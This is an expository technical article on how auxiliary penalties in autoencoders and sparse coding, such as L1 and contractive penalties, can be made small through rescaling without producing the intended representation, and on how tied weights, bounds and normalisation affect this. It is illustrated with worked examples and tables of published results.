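# Degenerate Optima of Auxiliary Regularisers in Learned Representations

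## Auxiliary penalties and when their optima are degenerate

An auxiliary regulariser, or penalty, is a term that engineers add to a neural network's main objective to give its internal representation a useful shape, such as few active units or an even spread over many directions. A degenerate optimum is a solution that makes the penalty small without giving the representation that shape. Designers were already guarding against the simplest case in 2011. The problem still occurs, and *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to look for interpretable patterns in the activations of language models.

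### The total loss and a small example

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The activations at a chosen layer, read as a vector, form the representation, or code. The encoder is the part of the network that maps the input to the code. A decoder maps the code back to the input, and the two together form an autoencoder.

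Training is a search for weights that make a single number, the loss, small. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small step downhill, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the slopes at each step from a small random batch of examples. With a penalty, the loss is

L = T + λR

where T is the task loss (for an autoencoder, the squared difference between an input and its reconstruction, averaged over the data), R is the penalty, and λ is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. Gradient descent acts on the sum alone. A unit of loss saved through λR counts for as much as a unit saved through T, however the saving came about.

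Suppose the inputs are the points (1, 1) and (3, 3), which lie on one diagonal of the plane, and (1, −1), which lies on the other. The code also has two numbers, and the designer wants it to be sparse, with a single active unit that shows which diagonal the point is on. The penalty is L1, the sum of the absolute activations. Encoder A copies its input, so the code of (1, 1) is (1, 1), with an L1 of 2. Encoder B rotates the plane by 45 degrees, so (1, 1) becomes (1.41, 0), with an L1 of 1.41, and (1, −1) becomes (0, −1.41). A decoder can undo either encoder exactly, so T is zero for both. With λ = 0.1, the total loss on (1, 1) is 0.2 for A and 0.141 for B, so the penalty favours the sparse code, as intended.

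Without the penalty, A and B tie at zero. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) make the general point in the *Autoencoders* chapter of *Deep Learning* that an autoencoder's value lies in its code, so reproducing every input perfectly is not especially useful. When the code is at least as wide as the input, even a linear encoder and decoder can copy the input without learning anything about the data. A narrower code helps only if the network's capacity is limited, since a powerful enough encoder could in principle assign each training example a number. Penalties let the designer encourage structure while keeping a wide code and a capable network.

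A typical regulariser pushes the code to respond as little as possible to the input, and on its own it would produce a constant code. The reconstruction term counteracts this by forcing the network to distinguish the inputs it has to reconstruct. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) explain that combining the two terms keeps the code sensitive along the directions in which the data vary and makes it insensitive to the others. They add that success with one such penalty, which limits the derivatives of the encoder, depends strongly on the design of the encoder and decoder, particularly on tied weights, which make the two share parameters.

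### Definition

θ denotes all the weights. A setting θ* is a degenerate optimum when L has a minimum at θ*, R is at least as low there as at settings that have the intended property, and the codes at θ* lack that property. Only the last condition refers to something outside the loss, so you can't tell from the value of L whether it holds. Such an optimum is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

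Some losses have no minimum, and the definition has to cover them. Suppose encoder A multiplies its copied code by a small positive number s, and its decoder divides by s. The reconstruction stays perfect and the total loss on (1, 1) is 2λs, which is lower than the unshrunken B's loss once s is below 0.71. The loss approaches zero as s shrinks and the decoder's weights grow without bound, but it never reaches zero, because at s = 0 the decoder receives no information about the input. Such a limit counts as degenerate if the penalty falls and the property is missing all along the path to it. Shrinking B's code leads to the same limit, so the penalty no longer favours either the sparse code or the copy.

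Haeffele, You and Vidal (2020), in *A Critique of Self-Expressive Deep Subspace Clustering*, found both versions in one family of models. These models sort data into groups by learning codes for the points, with each group's codes in their own linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue through the origin). The penalty rewards codes that are each a combination of a few others. They proved that for most common architectures this penalty can become arbitrarily small while the reconstruction stays the same, so training can never reach the optimum, and they called the formulation "ill-posed". They then ruled out shrinking by requiring the codes as a whole to keep a minimum size. With this constraint the penalty has a minimum, but in the case they solved exactly, all the codes are zero except two, which are equal up to sign. A small network trained on 100 points from two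 parabolas came close to that arrangement.

### A two-part test

In practice, an optimum is degenerate when the penalty falls but an independent measure of the intended property is no better than in a network trained without the penalty. In the plane example, one could measure the largest unit's share of the code's absolute total. This share is 100% for encoder B and 50% for encoder A, and it stays at 50% however much A's code shrinks. L1 and a count of activations above a fixed threshold would not work as checks, because shrinking the code lowers L1 and eventually pushes every activation below the threshold.

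Haeffele and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on three image datasets, using the code of an earlier subspace-clustering system. They trained the same autoencoder with and without the penalty and measured clustering accuracy. The earlier system also cleaned up its coefficient matrix before clustering, so they tested both versions with and without that step.

| Image set | No penalty | With penalty | No penalty, cleaned up | With penalty, cleaned up |
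|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Yale B (faces) | 71.96% | 59.09% | 97.12% | 96.79% |
| COIL100 (objects) | 44.84% | 45.67% | 68.26% | 64.96% |
| ORL (faces) | 73.73% | 73.50% | 83.43% | 84.10% |

Clustering accuracy is higher with the penalty in two of the six comparisons, by less than one percentage point each time, and lower by almost 13 points in one. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from the clean-up step. Clustering accuracy measures only indirectly whether the codes lie in subspaces, so the table alone would be weak evidence. It is stronger alongside a proof that the penalty can fall without producing subspaces.

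*Spatially local mini-batching for implicit neural representations* (2026), which concerns networks that store a signal as a function of position, provides a less clear-cut case. One penalty was meant to make the coefficients in every layer decay geometrically. It fell throughout training, yet the decay did not appear inside the network. Both symptoms are present, but the penalty had some effect, since the coefficients shifted somewhat towards the intended order. Another penalty was meant to make the networks' basis vectors orthonormal (perpendicular and of unit length). The bases stayed far from orthonormal, but this penalty also stayed high, at 10 to 50 before weighting, so by the first half of the test it is an underweighted penalty rather than a degenerate optimum.

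The test alone cannot show that the loss itself is at fault, because training may have stopped before it reached any optimum, or the chosen measure may be too coarse to detect a real improvement. One also needs an argument about the loss's minima.

### Four things that resemble a degenerate optimum

An ordinary trade-off between T and R is not a defect. Suppose the decoder of B is fixed, so it cannot compensate for a smaller code. If the active unit for the point (1, 1) takes the value c, the loss is (1.41 − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = 1.41 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the code shrinks to 0.91 and the squared error rises to 0.25, but the code still has a single active unit, as the designer intended. The increase in error can be large. In *Spatially local mini-batching for implicit neural representations*, enforcing orthonormal bases raised the error by 34%. A λ above 2.83 would set the code of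 (1, 1) to zero, and a smaller λ would restore it. Adjusting λ does not prevent the shrinking copy, because 2λs tends to zero for every positive λ.

A poor local minimum is a setting from which every small step raises the loss, although a lower value exists elsewhere. Lu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from rescaling. Penalties that approximate L0 (the number of non-zero activations) more closely than L1 does, such as a sum of logarithms, can add many poor local minima. A better search or a smoother penalty can help with these. At a degenerate optimum, the optimiser has already minimised the loss, so a stronger one would only reach the same solution sooner. The two problems can overlap, since a solution that lacks the property the penalty was meant to encourage need not be a global minimum. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), which trains a network to predict its own future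 codes, adds a penalty when the codes vary too little. Giving every input the same code then adds a fixed amount to the loss, but this solution stops being a global minimum only if some more varied code achieves a lower total loss.

Different weights can also compute the same function. Take an autoencoder with one encoder weight u, one decoder weight w and the input 1, so that T = (1 − uw)². The pairs (1, 1), (0.5, 2) and (0.1, 10) all give zero loss. Without a penalty on the code, this rescaling symmetry is harmless because the designer has not asked for a particular scale. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, studied linear autoencoders with a code narrower than the input. Gradient descent in infinitely small steps preserves the balance between encoder and decoder weights, but SGD with steps of ordinary size slowly enlarges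 the decoder, even after the network has reached its best reconstruction. This drift does not make the function worse. A symmetry is harmful when moving along it changes the penalty without changing the property the penalty is meant to encourage.

When Lu and colleagues write of "degenerate minima", they mean solutions that defeat the purpose of the penalty. Mathematicians use "degenerate" in another sense. A critical point of the loss is a setting at which all the slopes are zero, and it is degenerate if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has determinant zero. This typically means that the loss is flat in some direction. At u = w = 1, all four second derivatives of (1 − uw)² equal 2, so the determinant is 2·2 − 2·2 = 0. The flat direction is the rescaling symmetry. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, call degeneracy in this sense an inherent feature of the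 loss landscapes of neural networks, including good ones. Neither sense implies the other. The network at u = w = 1 works perfectly, while the limit of the shrinking copy defeats the purpose of the penalty but is not a critical point, because no finite weights attain it.

### Three kinds

A model can lower an L1 penalty without making its code sparser by shrinking the code and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate. According to *Least Volume Analysis* (2024), the same rescaling makes a penalty on the volume that the codes occupy ineffective, unless there is a limit on how steeply the decoder's output can change with the code.

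Collapse occurs when an encoder gives different inputs the same code, or codes that span only a few dimensions. Le (2026) notes in *UR-JEPA* that a network trained only to predict one of its own codes from another can succeed with a constant encoder. Here the task loss itself can fall without the encoder learning useful codes, so designers add penalties to prevent this.

In the remaining kind of degenerate optimum, the network satisfies the penalty but lacks the property the penalty was meant to produce, often because the penalty is applied in the wrong place. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined networks whose penalty applies to the output of a small extra module behind the encoder. After one pass through the training data, differences between inputs made up only 3–5% of the energy (the summed squares) of the encoder's own codes. A penalty can also constrain the wrong distribution.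 *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) shows that codes can have the required overall spread while the context from which the network must predict them carries almost no information about them.

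## Shrinking the code and enlarging the decoder

The standard example of this failure concerns the contractive autoencoder. *Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Vincent and colleagues, 2011) proposed it to learn codes that hardly respond to small, irrelevant changes in the input.

### The contractive penalty

The Jacobian of an encoder is a matrix of derivatives, with one row for each unit of the code and one column for each number in the input. Each entry gives the rate at which one activation h_i changes with one input number x_j. The contractive penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of this matrix, which is the sum of its squared entries:

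R = Σ_ij (∂h_i/∂x_j)²

The loss uses the average of R over the training examples. *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Bengio and colleagues, 2012) explains that this average and the reconstruction term together should leave the code sensitive only to changes that turn one likely input into another.

The Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which the encoder stretches or shrinks small changes along a set of perpendicular directions. If the penalty works as intended, a few are large and the rest are small, which is the pattern the 2011 experiments found. The features were also useful for classification. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a classifier that started from the contractive encoder had an error rate of 1.14%, against 1.78% for one that started from an unpenalised autoencoder. The contractive encoder's average Jacobian norm (unsquared)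 was 24 times smaller than the unpenalised one's.

All the autoencoders in that comparison had tied weights, meaning the decoder matrix was the transpose of the encoder matrix. Rifai and colleagues remark in a footnote that this precludes "a mere global contracting scaling in the encoder and expansion in the decoder". They add that a contraction of equal strength at all distances from the training examples would be useless. Without a constraint of this kind, a small Jacobian norm is not evidence of good features.

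### Rescaling two linear layers

Shrinking the code and enlarging the decoder defeats the contractive penalty as well as the L1 penalty. *Autoencoders*, by Goodfellow and colleagues, points out that if the encoder multiplies its input by a small constant ε and the decoder recovers the input by dividing by ε, the contractive penalty approaches zero as ε does.

The derivation is short when both layers are linear. Let the code be h = Wx and the reconstruction Vh = VWx, where W and V are matrices. Replace W by εW and V by V/ε. The reconstruction becomes

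(V/ε)(εW)x = VWx

which is the same as before for every input, so the task loss T has not changed. The Jacobian of a linear encoder is W itself, whatever the input. The penalty was therefore the sum of the squared entries of W, and after the replacement it is ε² times that sum.

Suppose W and V are both the two-dimensional identity matrix, which copies the input, and λ = 0.1. The squared entries of W add up to 2, so the penalty contributes 0.2 to the loss. At ε = 0.01, the encoder's diagonal entries are 0.01 and the decoder's are 100, so the penalty falls to 0.1 × 2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002. Both singular values of the encoder fall from 1 to 0.01 but remain equal, so the code's sensitivity to irrelevant directions relative to relevant ones is unchanged.

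Now suppose that all the data lie on the diagonal through (1, 1). A good contractive code would keep that direction and drop the perpendicular one. The matrix with 0.5 in all four places does this. It leaves points on the diagonal unchanged, and its penalty contributes 0.1, half as much as the copy's. With the decoder fixed at the identity, the penalty therefore selects the right encoder. With a free decoder, the copy can shrink, and at ε = 0.01 its penalty is 5,000 times smaller than that of the unshrunken projection. The projection can shrink too, and at any given ε its penalty is still half the copy's, but both penalties go to zero as ε does, and so does the difference between them.

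Rifai and colleagues observe that for a linear encoder the contractive penalty is identical to weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. If the weights are tied, that sum covers both layers, but if they are untied, it covers only the encoder, so the decoder weights can grow without increasing the penalty.

A penalty on the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction would not have this fault, because VW does not change when W shrinks and V grows to compensate. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) considered this penalty in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* and showed that it is approximately equivalent to training an autoencoder to remove slight Gaussian noise from its input. They preferred to penalise the encoder's Jacobian because they meant to discard the decoder after training and wanted the code itself to be insensitive to small changes in the input.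 That is a sound reason, but penalising only the encoder makes the penalty depend on the code's scale.

### Why a larger λ does not help

The argument does not depend on linear layers or on this particular penalty. Suppose that R is never negative, and that for every setting θ of the weights there is a family of rescaled settings θ_s, one for each s > 0, such that T(θ_s) = T(θ) for all s and R(θ_s) tends to zero as s does. Then for every positive λ

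inf (T + λR) = inf T

where inf, the infimum, is the lowest value that a quantity reaches or approaches.

T + λR is never below T, so the left side is at least as large as the right. For the other direction, given any δ > 0, we can choose a θ whose task loss is within δ/2 of the infimum, and then an s small enough that λR(θ_s) is below δ/2. The total loss at θ_s is then within δ of inf T. Since δ was arbitrary, the two sides are equal.

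λ appears in the proof only when s is chosen, and a larger λ simply calls for a smaller s. In the two-dimensional example, raising λ from 0.1 to 1,000 multiplies the penalty term by 10,000. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 divides it by 10,000, and the term is back at 0.00002.

The L1 penalty also meets the condition because it shrinks in proportion to the code. Sparse autoencoders for language models therefore have the same problem unless their designers hold the scale fixed. Adding L1 to the contractive penalty would not help, because both vanish under the same rescaling. A second penalty helps only if it grows as the code shrinks. The result describes the values the loss can approach, but training that stops early may end far from them.

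### ReLU and sigmoid units

Most encoders are not linear, but the same rescaling works exactly for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying z by any positive ε multiplies the output by ε. The unit's bias (the constant added to its weighted input) must therefore be scaled by ε along with its weight. For example, a unit with weight 2 and bias −1 outputs 5 for the input 3. With weight 0.02 and bias −0.01 it outputs 0.05, and a decoder weight 100 times as large makes up the difference. If the bias stayed at −1, the unit would output zero. A unit's derivative is its weight when the unit is active and zero otherwise, so the rescaling again multiplies the contractive penalty by exactly ε².

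*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that this symmetry holds separately at every hidden unit whose activation function is linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU, so each unit of the code can shrink by its own factor. It also proves that the gradient of a loss with this symmetry is perpendicular to the direction of rescaling. The task loss therefore has zero slope in that direction, and any slope in the total loss comes from the penalty. Adding layers to the encoder doesn't prevent the shrinking, because the last layer can be shrunk whatever the earlier layers compute.

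Sigmoid units, which Rifai and colleagues used, are a harder case because the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, is not homogeneous, so halving z does not halve the output. However, the curve is almost straight near any fixed bias. Around a bias of zero, it is close to 1/2 + z/4. An encoder with small weights stays in this nearly linear region, and a linear decoder can subtract the constant and scale up the remainder.

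This example uses one sigmoid unit with weight ε and bias zero, the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, and λ = 0.1. For each ε, the decoder below is the linear decoder with the smallest squared error.

| ε | Decoder weight | Mean squared error | λ × penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.0167 | 0.0025 | 0.0192 |
| 0.1 | 40.1 | 0.0000025 | 0.0000617 | 0.0000642 |
| 0.01 | 400 | below 0.000000001 | 0.000000625 | 0.000000625 |

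Here shrinking lowers the reconstruction error as well as the penalty, because the straight part of the curve distorts the input least.

The general result changes slightly for such units. As ε tends to zero, a single sigmoid layer approaches a linear encoder, so the lowest reachable total loss is no higher than the task loss of the best linear encoder with the same number of units. If the code is at least as wide as the input, that loss is zero and the earlier conclusion holds. In a narrower code, the best linear encoder keeps the directions in which the data vary most (their principal components). A curved encoder may reconstruct better, but it incurs a penalty that the shrunken linear one avoids. Raising λ then makes the problem worse, because above some value the shrunken linear code has the lower total loss.

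Sigmoid units can also lower the contractive penalty with large weights. The derivative of a unit with output h is h(1 − h) times its weight, which is tiny when h is close to 0 or 1. At ε = 10 in the example, the penalty term drops to about 0.00000001, but the unit can no longer distinguish 1 from 2 and the squared error rises to 0.25. A code with more units could avoid this loss by placing the units' thresholds between different inputs, which gives a nearly binary code. Tied weights do not prevent this saturation, and it evidently occurred in the contractive autoencoders. On MNIST, 86% of their units were below 0.05 or above 0.95 for an average image, compared with 50% in the unpenalised autoencoder. This is not a degenerate optimum in the same sense, because a saturated unit really is insensitive to small changes around the training examples, while it still separates inputs further apart.

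### Bounded decoders and finite precision

Real decoders have finite weights, so suppose the decoder can stretch distances by at most a factor B. In the diagonal example with λ = 0.1, the copy can then shrink only to ε = 1/B. At that scale, the penalty term is 0.2/B² for the copy and 0.1/B² for the projection, or 0.002 and 0.001 when B = 10. The loss has a proper minimum again, and the projection has the lower loss. Changing λ also has an effect again, and raising it to 10 would restore the original penalties of 0.2 and 0.1. Choosing λ this way requires knowing B, because the effective strength of the penalty is λ/B². If the bound is so loose that training never reaches it, the penalty has almost no effect.

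Weight decay on the decoder acts as a soft bound. If the loss includes μ times the sum of the squared decoder weights, with μ = 0.0001, the two terms for the copy are 0.2ε² and 0.0002/ε². Their sum reaches its minimum of 0.0126 at ε = 0.18. The projection, used as both encoder and decoder, can reach 0.0063, so it is still preferred, by a margin that depends on the product of λ and μ.

Without a bound, rounding errors mostly do not stop the shrinking in floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point format stores a number's scale separately from its digits, so multiplying by a power of two changes no digits until the number leaves the format's range. Take ε = 2⁻¹³, about 0.00012, in 16-bit floating point. The decoder's diagonal entries are 8,192, well inside the range, and the copy reconstructs (1, 1) exactly. The square of ε is 0.000000015, which rounds to zero in this format. If the penalty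 is computed in the same format, it is exactly zero while the code is not, so these weights attain a minimum that weights can only approach in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic the same thing happens once ε falls below about 3 × 10⁻²³.

Rounding to a fixed step limits the shrinking, because the decoder magnifies the rounding error along with the code. If the network rounds every activation to the nearest 1/256, the mean squared rounding error of one activation is about 0.0000013, so for two activations the loss is roughly 0.2ε² + 0.0000025/ε². This is lowest near ε = 0.06, where it is 0.0014, so shrinking stops only after the code has lost 94% of its size. Any noise of fixed size in the code would set a similar limit.

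### The precedent in sparse coding

Researchers had run into the same freedom of scale 15 years before the contractive autoencoder. Sparse coding describes an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, also called dictionary elements. Instead of an encoder network, it uses an optimiser to find the coefficients a_i that minimise the squared error plus a sparsity cost for each image. Training then adjusts the basis functions slightly to reduce the remaining error. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions this way on patches of natural scenes. The functions came to resemble the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. They adjusted the length of each basis function during training to keep the variance of all coefficients equal, according to a figure caption.

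Olshausen (1996) explains in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* that the algorithm has to keep the basis functions normalised because they would otherwise grow without bound. Dividing a coefficient by 100 and making its basis function 100 times longer lowers the sparsity cost without changing the reconstructed image.

The damage depends on the form of that sparsity penalty. One version in the 1996 experiments was log(1 + a²), summed over the coefficients. The codes (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) have the same total energy, but their penalties are 1.61 and 2.20, so the sparse code has the lower penalty. Dividing the coefficients by 100 reduces the penalties to 0.00039992 and 0.00039996, which almost eliminates the preference for the sparse code, because for small a the logarithm is nearly equal to a², which depends only on the energy. This matters most when there are more basis functions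 than input dimensions, because many sets of coefficients then reproduce the same image. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, rely on the sparsity penalty to select only the functions that an image needs.

With the absolute value |a| as the cost, the sparse code keeps its relative advantage, but making all basis functions c times longer has the same effect as dividing λ by c. Olshausen describes the basis functions as learning from the error that the sparsity cost introduces. As λ/c approaches zero, that error disappears for any set of functions that can represent all images, even a random set, so the functions have little left to learn from.

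Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, divided each coefficient by its own root-mean-square size before applying the cost. A coefficient of 4 whose typical size is 2 then counts the same as a coefficient of 0.04 whose typical size is 0.02. They also kept the length adjustment.

Olshausen thought normalisation "rather ad hoc" and looked for a term in the loss that would stop the basis functions growing. If each coefficient has a spread of plausible values with standard deviation σ instead of a single best value, the expected squared error increases by σ² times the squared length of the basis function. For σ = 0.1 this adds 0.01 at length 1 and 100 at length 100, so the loss now penalises growth. Fixed-size noise sets the same limit, but here it is derived from a probabilistic model. In a preliminary trial with such a spread, he found no significant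 difference in the solution, but he had kept the basis functions normalised, so the trial did not test whether the new term could replace normalisation.

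## Tied weights

A tied autoencoder uses the transpose of the encoder matrix as its decoder, so the decoder cannot grow to compensate when the encoder shrinks. If all the weights shrink to a tenth of their size, the code does too. In a linear network the reconstruction then shrinks to a hundredth of its size, and the task loss rises.

### The linear case

Suppose the data vary along a single direction, with mean zero and variance a². A tied linear autoencoder has one weight w, so the code is wx and the reconstruction is w²x. The mean squared error is a²(1 − w²)² and the contractive penalty is w². With q = w², the total loss is

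L = a²(1 − q)² + λq

The slope of the loss with respect to q is −2a²(1 − q) + λ, which is zero at q = 1 − λ/(2a²). If λ is at least 2a², the loss rises from q = 0, so the minimum is at q = 0. Otherwise the minimum loss is λ − λ²/(4a²). With a = 1 and λ = 0.1, this gives q = 0.95 and a loss of 0.0975, of which 0.095 is penalty. The tied autoencoder therefore has a true minimum, at w = 0.975, whereas an untied one could bring the same loss arbitrarily close to 0 by shrinking its encoder weight.

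The result extends to several directions if the code is at least as wide as the input. Let W be the encoder and M = WᵀW the matrix that turns an input into its reconstruction. The contractive penalty, the sum of the squared entries of W, equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M. In coordinates along the principal components of the data, with variances a_i², the loss is

L = Σ_i a_i² [(1 − M_ii)² + Σ_{j≠i} M_ji²] + λ Σ_i M_ii

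The off-diagonal entries only add to the error, so at the minimum they are zero. Each direction then has its own q, given by the same formula as before. The table shows q for three directions.

| λ | Variance 1 | Variance 0.25 | Variance 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With tied weights, the penalty works as intended. The singular values of the encoder's Jacobian are the square roots of these numbers, so at λ = 0.1 they are 0.97, 0.89 and 0. The code keeps the two directions in which the data vary most and ignores the third, whose variance is below λ/2. A larger λ drops more directions, so λ again controls how many the code keeps. The penalty also shrinks the directions it keeps, which is an ordinary trade-off with the task loss, and at λ = 1 even the strongest is reconstructed at half its size.

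A penalty on both layers can also produce tied weights without an explicit constraint. For two weights u and w with a fixed product, u² + w² is smallest when they are equal in size. In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, though only for linear layers, that if the loss includes λ times the squared weights of both layers, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder at every critical point. Their penalty counts each direction twice, so their formula in the one-direction case is q = 1 − λ/a². Halving λ gives exactly the tied solution.

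### The contractive autoencoder experiments

The 2011 experiments that established the contractive penalty all relied on tied weights. Rifai and colleagues trained a layer of sigmoid units without labels, used its weights to initialise a classifier with 1,000 hidden units, and trained the whole classifier on labelled images. They chose λ and other settings by the error on separate validation images. The comparison included denoising autoencoders, which learn to reproduce a clean input from a corrupted copy, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model whose features have the same form. The table gives each model's average Jacobian norm before training on labels, as a multiple of the contractive autoencoder's.

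| Model | MNIST error | Jacobian norm | Grey CIFAR-10 error | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 1.14% | 1 | 47.86% | 1 |
| Denoising, Gaussian noise | 1.18% | 1.2 | 54.81% | 2.1 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.30% | 3.4 | – | – |
| Denoising, masked inputs | 1.57% | 10.8 | 49.03% | 2.0 |
| Weight decay | 1.68% | 6.8 | 55.03% | 14.5 |
| No penalty | 1.78% | 24.0 | 55.47% | 18.7 |

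CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, here converted to greyscale. The contractive autoencoder has the lowest error and the lowest norm on both datasets. In the other rows, error and norm correspond only roughly. On CIFAR-10, the two denoising autoencoders have almost the same norm, but their errors differ by nearly six percentage points. Two stacked contractive layers had a lower error than three denoising layers on four of seven harder image datasets.

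A small norm could still have come from uniform shrinking, so a separate measurement by Rifai and colleagues matters more here. They took a validation image and a random point at distance r from it, and divided the distance between the two codes by r. A linear encoder that shrinks everything equally would give the same ratio at every r. In the contractive autoencoder, the ratio first rose with r and fell only when the units saturated, so the contraction was strongest near the data, as intended. Without a penalty, the ratio fell from the start.

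Alain and Bengio later remarked that success with this penalty depends strongly on tied weights, and that tying makes the decoder contract as well. The same happens in the linear case, where the encoder and decoder each multiply a direction by the square root of q, which is below 1. Neither observation shows how much tying contributed, because the 2011 comparison included no untied contractive autoencoder.

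### Gains, normalisation and initialisation

Tying the matrices is not enough if another parameter can change the scale. With a learnable gain g between the encoder and the decoder, the reconstruction is gw²x. If w = 0.1 and g = 100, the reconstruction is exact, and for λ = 0.1 the penalty term is 0.001, which goes to zero as w does. Applying the penalty after the gain doesn't help, because the penalised code is then gwx, and w = 10 with g = 0.01 again gives an exact reconstruction and a penalty term of 0.001. A free scale after the decoder has the same effect as a gain applied after the penalty.

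Batch normalisation divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation over a batch of examples. It usually then applies a learned gain, which makes the escape possible again. Without that gain, exact reconstruction fixes a single unit's weight. Its normalised activation is x/a for any positive w, so the tied decoder returns wx/a, which equals x only if w = a. A wide code can still reduce the penalty by using n identical units, each with the weight a/n. Together they reconstruct x exactly and still encode a single direction, but the penalty on their activations before normalisation totals a²/n instead of a².

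Many sparse autoencoders have tied weights only at the start of training, with no constraint on later steps. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) describes this tied initialisation as a default in SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks and training code. For example, the encoder and decoder weights might both start at 1, with a = 1, λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The reconstruction is then perfect, so only the penalty has a nonzero gradient, and it acts on the encoder alone. The first step moves the encoder weight to 0.98 and leaves the decoder weight at 1. The second moves them to 0.964 and 1.004, and the gap continues to widen.

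The starting point can still affect where training ends. On MNIST, Jedryszek and Crook compared sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds. With tied initialisation and decoder columns of fixed length, 48% of features had a close match in another run, against 4% with neither. When the encoder directions also had to match, the shares were 1.7% and zero. The experiment did not separate the effects of the two changes.

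Im, Belghanzi and Memisevic (2015) report in *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders* that untied autoencoders very often learn similar encoder and decoder weights. On MNIST, they scored the symmetry of the matrix that relates small changes in the input to changes in the reconstruction. Tied weights give 100%, a large matrix of independent random numbers would give about 50%, and their untied networks reached 95% to 99%. However, a network could have a perfect score and still have a vanishing code, because dividing the encoder by 100 and multiplying a linear decoder by 100 leaves that matrix unchanged at corresponding points.

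Tying also doesn't guarantee that a network has learned anything. According to *Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders* (2019), a very wide tied ReLU network can reconstruct its input almost perfectly with random weights. The paper gives a formula for the expected error, which at the best choice of weight variance reduces to (2d + 3)/m of the input's squared length, for d input dimensions and m units. With d = 100 and m = 20,300, that is 1%, which leaves little reconstruction error for training to reduce. A contractive penalty would still have an effect, because the random code's penalty is about d, the same as for a copy of the input, and a projection onto fewer directions would have a lower penalty.

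### What tying costs

Tying halves the number of weights. *Switched linear encoding with rectified linear autoencoders* (2013) describes it as implicitly constraining the dictionary to be orthonormal. This constraint is harmful when good features are not perpendicular.

For example, the unit decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.5, 0.866) are 60 degrees apart. If the input is d₁ alone, the right code is (1, 0). A tied encoder computes (1, 0.5) because d₂ overlaps with d₁, and the reconstruction has a squared error of 0.25. An untied encoder can use the rows (1, −0.577) and (0, 1.155), each of which points 30 degrees away from its own decoder direction. Each row has an inner product of 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with the other, so the code is (1, 0), and the input 2d₁ correctly gives (2, 0). When there are more features than dimensions, no encoder can achieve these inner products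 for every pair of features, but an encoder can approximate them for features that are often active together.

How much tying the weights harms a real sparse autoencoder depends on what else training can adjust. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) trained versions with 16,384 features on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The decoder columns always had length 1, and every version started with tied weights. The table shows the share of variance that the reconstruction missed and the share of dead features, which were never active on the test data. TopK keeps the 40 largest activations for each input, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

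| Encoder | TopK: error | TopK: dead | JumpReLU: error | JumpReLU: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 11.8% | 0.00% | 10.0% | 0.02% |
| Tied, with bias | 8.6% | 0.00% | 8.6% | 0.48% |
| Tied, with gain | 9.1% | 0.00% | 8.7% | 0.62% |
| Tied, with gain and bias | 8.5% | 0.01% | 8.5% | 0.90% |
| Untied, no bias | 8.3% | 0.54% | 8.3% | 17.62% |

Strict tying clearly hurts performance, but adding a bias recovers 3.2 of the 3.5 points lost for TopK and 1.4 of the 1.7 lost for JumpReLU. Sharing directions may hurt more than the remaining gap in the table suggests, because the untied version had no bias. Each row also comes from a single training run. The gain was safe here because both methods control the number of active features, which rescaling does not change, and neither uses an L1 penalty that rescaling could reduce.

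Strict tying affects the directions of the learned features as well as reconstruction error. In the strictly tied versions, features that were often active together became nearly perpendicular, while a bias, a gain or a free encoder let them overlap. Costa and Tolooshams do not claim that either arrangement is better, but if two related concepts have similar directions in the language model, strict tying would distort them.

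The drawback of tying is easier to see for sigmoid units, because tying also prevents the useful shrinking of encoder weights that keeps these units on the straight part of their curve. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) reports this shrinking in an untied network trained on grey CIFAR-10 images. With K units, that network reached the error of the best K-dimensional linear reconstruction, while the tied network did not reach even the error of the best one-dimensional reconstruction. In the earlier example with one sigmoid unit and four inputs, shrinking brought the untied error close to zero. With a tied decoder, a free output bias and the unit's own bias set to zero, the lowest squared error in that example is about 0.19, at a weight near 3.1.

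### Aligned training

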